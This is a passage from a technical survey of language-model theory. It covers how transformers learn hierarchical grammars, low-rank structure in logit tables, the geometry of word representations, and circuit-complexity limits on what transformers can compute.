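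The theory predicts that loss falls in steps, one for each new level the model learns. Transformers trained on such strings showed these steps at roughly the predicted amounts of data. No one has proved that ordinary training follows this strategy. Cagnetta and colleagues had proved only that a two-layer network looking at a single group of tokens can learn the first set of synonyms in one training step.

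### The order in which transformers learn the levels

*How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) compared transformers with the exact calculation throughout training. A binary tree with four levels and rules of unequal probability generated strings of 16 tokens from a vocabulary of four. The main task was to restore one hidden token using the tokens on both sides. When the tree's shape is known, belief propagation gives the exact probabilities. It is a simplified form of the inside algorithm, with a second pass that carries information back down the tree.

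They also made versions of the source with the upper levels filtered out. To filter at level $k$, they drew the symbols at that level independently given the top symbol, without changing each symbol's own probability, and generated everything below as usual. This leaves correlated blocks of eight tokens for $k=1$, four for $k=2$ and two for $k=3$. For $k=4$, the tokens are connected only through the top symbol. Each version has its own exact predictor.

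A transformer trained on the full source first made predictions close to those of the exact predictor for the most filtered version. It then matched the predictors for larger and larger blocks, and finally the one for the full tree, so it learned short-range structure before long-range structure. Because the rules had unequal probabilities, this order does not depend on the random hierarchy model's assumption that all rules are equally likely.

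The comparison also held when the test data differed from the training data. In the classification task, a transformer trained on a filtered source and tested on the full one reached the same accuracy as the exact predictor for the filtered source, although this was no longer the best possible accuracy. This match is better evidence than high accuracy alone, since many methods could do well on familiar data. On uniformly random strings, the predicted probabilities still correlated strongly with the exact ones, though less closely.

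The evidence about the internal computation is weaker. Attention covered larger blocks in successive layers, and probes on later layers could recover hidden symbols higher in the tree. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also designed a transformer that carries out belief propagation with one head and one layer per level. They present it as a plausible implementation and do not say that the trained networks use exactly this one. An earlier design for trees of unknown shape needed twice as many layers as tokens.

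### Transformers against convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides a small filter along the sequence, using the same weights at every position. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, predicted that this would help on the random hierarchy model. Once the filter has learned which nearby pairs are synonyms, it recognises them everywhere. The network can then look for correlations between the last token and distant hidden symbols, which are stronger than correlations with distant pairs of tokens. This lowers the requirement from $v\,m^{2\ell+1}/(1-f)$ to $v\,m^{\ell+2}/(1-f)$. For $v=16$, $m=4$ and $s=2$, the predicted numbers of strings are:

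| Levels reconstructed | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 22,000 | 5,500 |
| 3 | 350,000 | 22,000 |

The experiments agreed with the predicted rates of improvement. In this example, a transformer's excess loss falls roughly as $P^{-1/2}$ and a convolutional network's as $P^{-1}$. To find the cause of this difference, Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks with local filters whose weights could differ from place to place. These matched the convolutional networks for the first two steps, then slowed to the transformers' rate. Shared weights, rather than local connections alone, therefore account for most of the convolutional networks' later advantage.

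They also replaced parts of the tree beneath a string and measured how the final vectors changed. Both the transformers and the convolutional networks had learned to keep the hidden symbols and discard their exact wording. By the end of training, replacing a symbol changed the vectors a great deal, while choosing a different synonym for the same symbol hardly changed them.

This result does not mean that convolutional networks are better for language, because their filters exactly matched the width of the tree's branches and the simplified transformers had no feed-forward layers. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that attention may do better when the shape of the tree varies, because it can find related tokens at different distances.

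### An entropy for English from random trees

*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* applies trees to real text, and without any grammar rules. A language model splits a story into at most $K$ coherent segments, then splits each segment in the same way, and so on down to single tokens. The theory replaces these splits with random ones. It places $K-1$ dividers at random among the $n$ tokens of a segment, allowing empty pieces, so there are

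$$Z_K(n)=\binom{n+K-1}{K-1}$$

equally likely splits. A segment stops splitting when it is down to one token or when all the dividers fall at its ends. The entropy of the whole tree is the entropy of the first split plus the expected entropy of everything below it:

$$S(n)=\ln Z_K(n)+K\sum_{r=2}^{n-1}q_n(r)\,S(r),\qquad q_n(r)=\frac{Z_{K-1}(n-r)}{Z_K(n)}.$$

$S(n)$ is the entropy of a tree over $n$ tokens, and $q_n(r)$ is the probability that a given piece of an $n$-token segment contains $r$ tokens.

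For long texts, $S(n)$ grows in proportion to $n$. With $K=4$, the rate is about 2.5 nats per token, close to the loss of 2.56 that the study measured for Llama 3.3 70B on 925 Reddit stories.

Only $K$ was fitted, and the fit did not use the loss. Among the values tried, $K=4$ best matched the segment sizes in a sample of 50 stories. But $K$ must be a whole number, so the prediction changes in large jumps, and the same equation gives about 2.1 nats for $K=3$. Across four collections, the best $K$ rose from 2 for AI-written children's stories to 3 for human-written ones, 4 for fiction and 6 for modern poetry. The loss rose in the same order and stayed close to the predictions.

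The close match is hard to interpret because the tree records only the sizes of segments and none of the words. If each text has one tree, the entropy of the text equals the entropy of the tree plus the entropy of the words given the tree. A tree entropy of 2.5 nats would leave at most 0.06 nats per token for the words, which is far too little. Real trees must therefore have much less entropy than random ones. A control in the study supports this. In 100 stories, the model's segments matched 61% of clauses exactly, compared with 2% for random splits. The close match may therefore be partly a coincidence, even though $K$ seems to track a text's complexity.

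The paper states that its theory leaves out word choice, syntax and world knowledge, and describes the hierarchy as a major component of the entropy, not all of it. It also notes that the result can be sensitive to how the smallest segments split. Grammar constrains these segments the most.

### Where language departs from these models

The random hierarchy model gives every sentence the same tree, unlike real language, so a network never has to parse, or work out which tokens belong together. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) address this by letting each symbol have two or three children. The same three tokens may then come from one symbol or from parts of two, and a tree with three levels produces 8 to 27 tokens.

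Parley and colleagues prove that, with a large enough vocabulary, an algorithm can still recover the rules from correlations between the class and neighbouring pairs and triples. For triples, it first subtracts the correlations that come from pairs inside them. The amount of data needed still grows only polynomially with typical sentence length. For example, with 16 symbols per level, three levels, and a quarter of all pairs and triples in use, the formula gives a requirement of about a million sentences. They conjecture that deep networks need the same amount, and their experiments on convolutional networks support this. Transformers also followed the predicted growth, but they were tested only on grammars with little ambiguity. The task was to classify whole sentences, so it remains open whether attention has an advantage in next-token prediction when trees vary.

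Even this model does not allow recursive rules, which can apply inside their own output. Each level has its own symbols and every token lies at the same depth, so the model cannot include the rule NP → NP PP from the small grammar above. Parley and colleagues call this the main limitation and leave recursive rules to future work.

These grammars also do not represent what words refer to. The small grammar gives the keys being in the offices the same probability as the cabinets being there, regardless of the surrounding text. Parley and colleagues reply in part that hidden symbols need not be grammatical categories. They can stand for abstract ideas that many different strings express, and the theory then explains how a network learns to recognise an idea however it is worded. This accounts for paraphrase but not for consistency, because two branches in a context-free grammar develop independently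 once their common ancestor is fixed. For a character to keep the same name in chapters one and ten, every symbol on the path between the two mentions would have to carry that name.

Context-free grammars also cannot describe some sentence structures. In Swiss German, several nouns can come before their verbs in matching order, so the links between them cross instead of nesting. Cagnetta and Wyart acknowledge that context-free rules describe most syntactic forms but not all, and suggest studying the others next. They also cite experiments in which transformers, trained on data that fit both a hierarchical explanation and a simpler one, did not consistently learn the hierarchical one.

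Their strongest evidence from real text, which doesn't depend on a grammar, comes from training transformers on characters from Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia with contexts of different lengths. With a short context, the loss stopped improving once there was enough data to measure correlations across that context. For Shakespeare, the amount of data at which this happened grew as roughly the 2.8th power of the context length, so doubling the context required about seven times as much text. They had predicted this power from how correlations between characters decay with distance. The result supports the idea that more data makes more distant correlations usable, but any source with similar correlations could behave this way, even without a hidden tree. In their 2026 paper on scaling laws, Cagnetta and colleagues note that the grammar models had given no direct prediction of the scaling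 exponents for natural language. They obtained one by measuring the statistics of real text instead of using an artificial grammar.

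## Low-rank structure in tables of contexts and continuations

One approach looks for patterns in a table whose rows are contexts and whose columns are continuations. Each cell holds a number that measures how likely the continuation is after the context. The numbers can come from a model's output or from counts in a corpus, so this approach doesn't require looking inside a network or, unlike hidden Markov models and grammars, starting from a guess about how text arises. Chen and Murfet credit the idea to the linguist Zellig Harris, who proposed in 1954 that the meaning of words can be inferred from their distribution in text.

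A complete table would have too many rows to store, so the approach works only if most of the table is redundant. The usual measure of redundancy is rank.

### What rank means

The rank of a table is the smallest number of rows from which one can rebuild all the others by scaling and adding. For example, suppose a source emits the symbols a and b, and the log-odds that the next symbol is a, $\log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}$, equal $D$, the number of a's so far minus the number of b's. Each cell below gives the log-odds after the source emits the context and then the continuation.

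| Context | no continuation | a | b | aa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| a | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| aaa | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| bb | −2 | −1 | −3 | 0 |

The row for aaa is three times the row for a minus twice the row for ab. Every other row is also a combination of those two, because the cell for context $h$ and continuation $f$ is

$$D(h)+D(f)=\begin{pmatrix}D(h)&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\D(f)\end{pmatrix}.$$

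The table therefore has rank 2 even if it covers every possible string. The same holds if the log-odds are any fixed multiple of $D$.

The low rank depends on the cells holding log-odds. If they held the probability of a, the rank would keep growing as we added strings with new values of $D$. For a hidden Markov model, by contrast, the table of continuation probabilities has low rank, at most the number of hidden states.

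### The logit table of a language model

Golowich and colleagues study the table that they call the extended logit matrix. For a context $h$, a continuation $f$ and a possible next token $z$, the cell is

$$\log\hat p(z\mid hf)-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{z'\in V}\log\hat p(z'\mid hf),$$

the log-probability of $z$ after both strings, minus the average over the vocabulary. By the chain rule, one row contains everything needed to generate text after $h$.

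If $f$ is empty, low rank follows from the architecture. The last layer computes all the logits from one vector of a few thousand numbers, so the rank cannot be much higher than the length of that vector. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. It doesn't apply to longer continuations, because the network computes a new final vector from $h$ and $f$ together, and that vector could depend on the pair in any way. Even if the table for single tokens had rank 1, the rank of the extended table could grow exponentially with the length of the strings.

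To measure the rank, Golowich and colleagues took up to 10,000 contexts and 10,000 continuations from Wikipedia, none longer than 200 characters. A full table would have had about 10 trillion cells, so they kept only the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation. They then computed the singular values. Any table is a sum of rank-1 tables, and the singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ are the sizes of these pieces. Keeping the $r$ largest pieces gives the best approximation of rank $r$. The singular values fell roughly as a power law, $\sigma_i\approx C\,i^{-\alpha}$:

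| Model | Exponent $\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7b | 0.536 |
| OLMo-1b | 0.561 |
| Mamba-1.4b | 0.563 |
| Gemma-1b | 0.565 |
| Llama-1b | 0.573 |
| OLMo-1b before training | 0.374 |

Mamba has no attention, so the pattern is not peculiar to transformers.

The exponent matters because of a threshold at 1/2. An approximation of rank $r$ leaves out every singular value after the $r$th. For a table with $n$ rows, the share of the sum of squares that it misses is

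$$\frac{\sum_{i=r+1}^{n}i^{-2\alpha}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}i^{-2\alpha}}.$$

If $\alpha$ is above 1/2, the denominator approaches a finite limit as $n$ grows, so for any chosen accuracy, some fixed rank is enough for tables of every size. If $\alpha$ is below 1/2, the denominator grows without limit, and the necessary rank is proportional to $n$. When $\alpha$ is 0.374, missing no more than 10% requires a rank of about two thirds of the number of rows. The number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, so the necessary rank would also grow exponentially.

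The trained models' exponents are only slightly above the threshold. If OLMo-7b's power law held exactly in a table of unlimited size, a rank of about 9,000 would capture half of the sum of squares, and 90% would take a rank of about 40 trillion. The ranks needed could be lower, because the fit leaves out the largest singular value. They could also be higher, because Golowich and colleagues mention that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as the tables grow, and for OLMo-7b a fall of 0.04 would cross the threshold.

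They also turned each approximation back into next-token probabilities and measured the KL divergence from the model's own probabilities. The divergence fell as a power of the rank, and the curve barely changed when they made the table 16 times smaller. During OLMo-1b's training, the divergence at a given rank dropped sharply early on and then rose slowly. Nobody has explained why training produces low rank so early.

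Contexts with similar rows tend to have similar meanings. For example, the row for a passage about an airstrip in Nigeria was closest to the row for one about a Canadian military base that had partly become an airport. The linear relations between rows mostly held when the researchers scrambled the continuations into nonsense, and different trained models shared many of these relations. As a result, one can approximate a model's output for a given context from its outputs for other contexts.

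### An equivalent recurrent network

Exact low rank is equivalent to a simple recurrent design, the input-switched affine network (ISAN). It keeps a state $s_t$ of $r$ numbers and has a separate matrix for each token:

$$\hat p(\,\cdot\mid x_{\le t})=\mathrm{softmax}(B\,s_t),\qquad s_{t+1}=A_{x_{t+1}}s_t.$$

In the example with a and b, the state is the column $(D,1)$, and the matrices are

$$A_a=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_b=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\-\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

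Reading an a adds 1 to $D$, and reading a b subtracts 1. The softmax is the only nonlinear step.

Golowich and colleagues prove the equivalence for sequences of a fixed maximum length, with matrices that may differ from one position to the next. After context $h$, reading a continuation multiplies the state by fixed matrices, so all later logits are linear functions of the $r$ numbers in the state, and the table has rank at most $r$. Conversely, if the table has rank at most $r$, there are $r$ contexts of each length whose rows generate all the other rows for that length. Adding a token to one of these contexts gives a longer context, whose row is a linear combination of the rows chosen for the next length. The coefficients of these combinations form the matrix for that token.

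A small ISAN can do a surprising amount, but remembering exact text takes a large state. Golowich and colleagues' construction for repeating a random string of $n$ bits needs a state of $n+1$ numbers. A model that can quote any part of a long document may therefore need a rank that grows with the document's length. Their experiments used contexts too short to settle this.

### Learning from samples and from queries

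A source can have low rank and still be hard to learn. The standard example is noisy parity, in which the source emits $n$ random bits and then a final bit. The final bit is 1 if a secret subset of the $n$ bits contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise, except that noise sometimes flips it. The logit rank is at most 2, because all that matters about a prefix is whether the secret bits in it contain an odd number of 1s. Yet cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm can find the subset from samples. The bits in any smaller part of the subset are uncorrelated with the final bit, so a learner can't tell when it has found part of the subset.

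Next-token training also learns from samples, so low rank alone cannot explain why it succeeds on text. Text must have further structure that makes its rules discoverable. One candidate is the kind of measurable correlation that deep networks needed to learn the artificial grammars.

Noisy parity becomes easy if the learner can choose any context and see the logits for the next token. The learner queries a string of $n$ bits, then repeats the query with each bit flipped in turn. The prediction changes exactly when the flipped bit belongs to the secret subset, so $n+1$ queries reveal the whole subset. Golowich and colleagues prove that a learner with such queries can learn any ISAN in time polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size, the sequence length and the required accuracy. Their algorithm collects contexts whose rows are not linear combinations of the rows it already has. If the rank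 is $r$, it collects at most $r$ contexts for each length.

Real models have low rank only approximately. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) extends the guarantee to this case, provided the average error of the approximation falls with the rank $r$ at least as fast as $r^{-C}$ for some sufficiently large constant $C$. The error they measured for OLMo 2 1B falls as about $r^{-0.1}$, so halving it takes a rank about a thousand times higher. The theorem therefore does not yet cover the models that motivated it. A simplified version of the algorithm produced a rank-4,000 imitation of TinyStories-8M, a very small model of children's stories. Its sentences were readable but odd, such as one about a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

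### The rank of text itself

A model's table may differ from the table of its training text. Research on the softmax bottleneck began with the suspicion that natural text has too high a rank for a model's last layer to reproduce. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) tested this using next-token distributions from the text. A logit table of rank 2,560, the width of a model with 2.8 billion weights, fitted these distributions far better than even the largest trained models did.

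On this sample, then, the softmax bottleneck does not explain the models' errors. But any table with 2,560 rows or fewer has rank at most 2,560, so the strength of the result depends on how many contexts the sample contains. The paper does not establish whether the rank would stay low in a larger sample.

### Modes and the geometry of the loss

Chen and Murfet also study the table of the text, but they use probabilities instead of logits. The probabilities of all strings of $k+l$ tokens form a tensor, an array with $k+l$ indices. Grouping the first $k$ tokens into a context $x$ and the last $l$ into a continuation $y$ turns the tensor into a table. They weight the contexts by frequency and split the table into pieces called modes:

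$$q(y\mid x)=\sum_\alpha \sigma_\alpha\,u_\alpha(y)\,v_\alpha(x).$$

Each mode is a pattern in the text. The singular value $\sigma_\alpha$ is its strength, $v_\alpha$ shows which contexts it involves, and $u_\alpha$ shows which continuations it makes more likely. If a context is always followed by the same continuation, and that continuation never follows anything else, the pair is a mode by itself, and its strength is the square root of the context's probability. The strength is 0.1 for a context with probability 1% and 0.001 for one with probability one in a million.

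Chen and Murfet computed modes for the Pile, a large collection of text, without the frequency weights. One of the strongest modes connected contexts such as "in response" and "in order" with the next token "to". Another connected an opening bracket and a Roman numeral with a closing bracket.

Dropping the weak modes leaves a coarser version of the text's distribution. Chen and Murfet ask whether a measurement of a trained network would notice the change. The measurement is the local learning coefficient, which describes the shape of the loss around the trained weights $w^*$. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\varepsilon$,

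$$V(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{\lambda}(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is the coefficient and $m$ is a positive integer. Consider a model with two weights. If the loss is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the region is a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$ and the other weight has no effect, the region is a strip of width $2\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. A low coefficient means that many changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged, so the model is effectively simpler than its number of weights suggests.

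Nobody can measure this volume directly in a large network. Researchers instead start a random walk at the trained weights. Each step follows the gradient, adds noise and includes a pull back towards the start. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\overline{L_n(w)}-L_n(w^*)\big),$$

where $L_n$ is the loss on $n$ samples, the bar is an average over the walk, and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, which sets how strongly the walk follows the gradient relative to the noise.

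The proof compares two walks with identical noise, one using the full distribution and one using the coarse distribution. It assumes that the dropped modes barely affect the loss or its gradient anywhere the walks go. Each step can then push the walks only slightly apart, while the pull towards the start brings them back together. The average losses therefore stay close, and so do the two estimates of $\lambda$.

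This may explain why the estimates look sensible even though the weights of a trained language model are probably not at a minimum of the loss, as the definition requires. The weights may be near a minimum of the loss for the patterns that the network has already learned. Chen and Murfet also suggest that $\beta$ works like a resolution setting, so raising it makes the estimate sensitive to weaker modes.

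The proof relies heavily on its assumptions that some modes hardly affect the loss or the gradient, since a measurement built from losses and gradients will naturally miss such modes. Chen and Murfet argue that the assumptions are plausible, but they don't measure these effects in a trained network. The theorem also requires the curvature of the loss to stay below a limit, which is 30 with the settings they use for Pythia-6.9B, an open language model. The nearest figure they could find was 150, for a small image network, and they found none for large transformers.

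### Months on a circle

A much smaller table, with single words as both rows and columns, already predicts some of the geometry inside language models. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_i$ the frequency of word $i$. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use the table

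$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\frac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j},$$

which is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict. Word-embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector, learn only from these pair statistics. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that the coordinates of the vectors are the table's strongest eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

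Number the months from 1 to 12, and suppose that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them, so $M_{ij}=C(i-j)$, with December next to January. Let $\theta=2\pi/12$. Then

$$\sum_j C(i-j)\cos\theta j=\sum_d C(d)\cos\theta(i-d)=\Big(\sum_d C(d)\cos\theta d\Big)\cos\theta i.$$

The sine terms cancel because $C(d)=C(-d)$. The values $\cos\theta i$ therefore form an eigenvector, and by the same argument so do the values $\sin\theta i$, with the same eigenvalue. Together they give month $i$ the coordinates $(\cos\theta i,\sin\theta i)$, up to scale, so the months lie on a circle in calendar order. Multiples of $\theta$ give further pairs of coordinates. Their eigenvalues are smaller when co-occurrence falls smoothly as months get further apart, so they distort the circle only slightly.

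Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. The theory correctly predicts that years form an open curve, since they do not wrap around. For the 48 contiguous US states, a similar calculation that assumes co-occurrence depends only on distance gave patterns close to those in the models. The theory also predicts how accurately a linear probe can read the year from a given number of coordinates, and the Wikipedia vectors matched that prediction.

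In one test, they deleted all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia table. The 1,000-dimensional vectors, computed for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, still placed the months in a circle in the right order. The order came from other seasonal words, since "ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". The corresponding eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of words that depend on the time of year, while the deletion changes only 144 cells. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

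This analysis leaves out May because the word is also a verb, and a single fixed vector has to represent both uses. A language model can use context to distinguish them. When the prompt made the meaning of "May" clear, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer, which the theory does not explain. The proofs and the deletion test concern word vectors, so the evidence for language models is that their representations have matching shapes. A transformer could learn the same shapes from longer-range statistics with the same symmetry.

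### Texts as objects in a category

Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos (2021), in *An enriched category theory of language*, give the table an algebraic form. A category is a collection of objects with arrows between them, in which an arrow from $x$ to $y$ and one from $y$ to $z$ combine into an arrow from $x$ to $z$. In this case the objects are texts, and the arrow from $x$ to $y$ carries a number between 0 and 1, the probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ that $x$ continues as $y$. The category is "enriched" because its arrows carry values. The values have to satisfy

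$$\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi(z\mid y)\le\pi(z\mid x).$$

With the made-up probabilities used earlier, the probability of going from "The" to "The cat" and then to "The cat sat" is $0.001\times0.02=0.00002$. This equals the probability of going directly from "The" to "The cat sat", so for successive extensions of a text the rule is just the chain rule.

Each text $x$ also defines a function that assigns $\pi(y\mid x)$ to every text $y$. This function is the row for $x$ in a table of continuation probabilities. A standard construction, the Yoneda embedding, places these rows in a larger category of similar functions. Bradley and colleagues locate meaning in this category, where they can define logical operations such as entailment.

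*The magnitude of categories of texts enriched by language models* (Bradley and Vigneaux, 2025) builds the category from an actual model's next-token probabilities, with an end token and a maximum length. It defines the distance from $x$ to $y$ as $-\ln\pi(y\mid x)$. The distance from "The" to "The cat sat" is then 10.8, the sum of 6.9 for adding "cat" and 3.9 for adding "sat". The reverse distance is infinite because a text never continues as a shorter one.

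They then calculate the magnitude of this space, a general notion of size for enriched categories. To find it, form the matrix with entries $\pi(y\mid x)^t$, invert it and add up the entries of the inverse. Each text can grow out of its beginning in only one way, token by token, so the inverse is simple. It has 1 on the diagonal, $-p(a\mid x)^t$ where $y$ is $x$ plus one token $a$, and 0 elsewhere. The sum is

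$$\mathrm{Mag}(t)=N+\sum_x\Big(1-\sum_a p(a\mid x)^t\Big),$$

where $N$ is the number of possible complete outputs and $x$ runs over all unfinished texts. The derivative at $t=1$ is the sum of the entropies of the model's next-token distributions. Unlike the loss, this sum gives every context equal weight, so gibberish counts as much as ordinary sentences. It therefore says little about how predictable real text is.

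The categorical account has apparently made no testable prediction of its own. Bradley and Vigneaux's theorems hold for every autoregressive model, even an untrained one, so no measurement of a model could contradict them. Bradley and Vigneaux cite a 2024 experiment by Liu and colleagues as support for treating the rows as meanings. But the idea that a text's continuations reveal its meaning does not require category theory, and the similar rows that Golowich and colleagues found illustrate it equally well. A test of the categorical account in particular would have to use its logical operations, for example by predicting the row of a combined phrase from the rows of its parts and checking it against a trained model.

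## What a transformer can compute over a sequence

A transformer's architecture limits which tables of continuation probabilities it can produce. The network applies the same number of layers to a context of ten tokens as to one of a million, but some problems seem to need more steps as the input grows.

### Networks as recognisers of languages

A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule, such as all strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s. A network recognises the language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others. In the usual set-up, described in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a last step turns the vector at the final position into a number between 0 and 1, and the network accepts the string if that number is at least one half. The same weights must give the right answer for strings of every length.

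Limits on what a model can recognise also limit what it can predict. Suppose a text lists fifty coin flips and then states whether the number of heads was odd or even. A model that cannot recognise parity cannot reliably predict that last word, even though an ideal predictor assigns it probability 1.

Real transformers are awkward to prove things about, so theorists idealise them, and the results depend on how they do it:

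- **Attention.** Softmax gives every position some weight. Hard attention puts all the weight on the position with the highest score. If several positions tie, "unique" hard attention picks one of them and "average" hard attention averages them.
- **Precision.** With a fixed number of bits, a network cannot average over a long context. If weights have eight binary places, a weight of 1/n rounds to zero once n passes 512. Theorists therefore usually let the number of bits grow like log n, which is enough to write down a position (10 bits for a thousand tokens, 20 for a million).
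- **Position encoding.** Decoders with unique hard attention and no position encoding recognise exactly the "star-free" languages, a class that excludes the strings of even length. A position encoding that alternates between two values solves that problem at once, because the network only has to read the value at the last token.

### Why one symbol gets lost in a long context

In 2020 Michael Hahn proved a limit on how much one symbol can change a transformer's output, and much of the later work tries to get around it. An attention head that spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 tokens, with value 1 for each 1 and value 0 for each 0, outputs the share of 1s. If there are 500 of them, changing a 0 to a 1 moves the output from 0.500 to 0.501. That change also flips the parity (whether the number of 1s is even or odd), so to compute parity the rest of the network has to turn a difference of 0.001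 into opposite answers. If the later steps can magnify a difference by at most a fixed factor $K$, the final output changes by at most $K/1000$, or $K/1{,}000{,}000$ with a million tokens.

This can also happen when attention is uneven. If the other scores are equal, a token's score must exceed them by $\ln(n-1)$ for it to get half the weight among $n$ tokens. That gap is 6.9 for a thousand tokens and 13.8 for a million. If the vectors have bounded size, the scores are bounded too, so every weight eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

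Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, worked out what happens with several layers. Changing the first token moves the first layer's output at position $j$ by about $1/j$. The second layer averages these changes, which gives

$$\frac1n\Big(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\Big)\approx\frac{\ln n}{n}.$$

Each further layer can add another factor of $\ln n$. For a network with $L$ layers, changing any one token before the last therefore moves the output by at most

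$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n},$$

where $C$ depends on the network but not on $n$. Some networks do reach this rate. With $C=1$, the bound is:

| Layers | 1,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.000014 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.0026 |

Hahn's result assumes softmax attention, bounded position encodings, and position-wise steps that magnify differences by at most a fixed factor. Barcelo and colleagues explain that if we also require a minimum gap between the outputs for yes and no, these transformers can solve only trivial problems. They can't even decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s when the counts are close. Without this requirement, a network may give the right answer with a probability of 0.5005, which counts as recognition even though the loss on that token is close to the one bit expected from a coin flip.

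Dropping one of the other assumptions can also change the result. Idealised layer normalisation rescales the pair (0.001, −0.001) to (1, −1), so it can magnify a small difference without limit. Real implementations add a small constant that caps the magnification. Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that a transformer's theoretical power can change drastically depending on how one models layer normalisation.

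### From layers to circuits

Hahn's argument covers problems in which a few symbols can change the answer. To find limits that apply to every problem, theorists translate the network into Boolean circuits, one for each input length $n$. A Boolean circuit is a set of logic gates wired together without loops. The class AC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

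Here is a sketch of the translation for a transformer of fixed width whose numbers have about $\log n$ bits:

1. Most steps combine a fixed number of these short numbers, so a lookup table can replace them. Two 10-bit numbers have about a million possible combinations, and in general the table's size is a power of $n$. A shallow circuit can hold such a table. This covers embeddings, dot products, exponentials, divisions and feed-forward layers.
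2. The sum in attention runs over all $n$ positions, which is too many for a table. Majority gates can do it. With some constant inputs added, a majority gate tests whether at least $k$ of $n$ bits are 1. One such gate for every $k$, all working at once, gives the exact count. Counting the bits in each binary column and then combining the counts gives the sum, still at fixed depth.
3. Each layer therefore becomes a circuit of fixed depth. A network with $L$ layers needs about $L$ times that depth, however long the input is.

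Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the results for different idealisations:

| Attention | Precision | Every recognisable language is in |
|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Any rational numbers | AC0 |
| Softmax or average hard | Fixed | AC0 |
| Softmax or average hard | About log n bits | TC0 |

The first row matters because AC0 provably does not contain majority. These theorems concern encoders, in which every position can also use later tokens. Encoders are stronger recognisers than the decoders used as language models, so the limits apply to decoders too. If vector width can grow as a power of $n$, transformers with the precisions in the last two rows can solve every problem in AC0 and TC0 respectively.

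### Tracking five cups

Many problems that look sequential are in TC0. Parity, for example, depends only on the number of 1s, not their order, so a circuit can count them all at once.

When someone shuffles cups, the order of the swaps matters. Swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 leaves a different arrangement from making the same swaps in reverse order. A person would follow the swaps one at a time. It is faster to combine neighbouring pairs of swaps into single rearrangements, then combine neighbouring pairs of those, and so on. This reduces 1,000 swaps to one rearrangement in 10 rounds, and a million in 20. The number of rounds grows like $\log n$ for $n$ swaps, but a network of fixed depth can carry out only a fixed number of rounds.

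NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve using gates with at most two inputs. David Barrington proved that tracking five cups as they are rearranged is NC1-complete, so a TC0 circuit for this problem would yield TC0 circuits for everything in NC1. Five is the smallest number of cups for which the problem is NC1-complete. The rearrangements of four cups break down into stages in which order doesn't matter, and TC0 circuits can handle those stages by counting.

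If TC0 and NC1 are different, no fixed-depth, log-precision transformer can track five cups at every length in one pass. Most theorists believe that NC1 is larger than TC0, but this still appears to be unproved in early December 2026. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), from November, still has to assume that they differ. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of theorems from an internal OpenAI model up to 7 October, lists no result on TC0 against NC1. Anthropic's computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, the most prominent complexity result of that autumn, separates two classes of algebraic computation. Lance Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

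### Chain of thought as a Turing machine

A transformer that generates intermediate tokens can use them as memory. Tracking the order of five cups through a series of swaps then becomes easy, because the model can write down the current arrangement after each swap. This takes one token per swap if the vocabulary has a token for each of the 120 arrangements.

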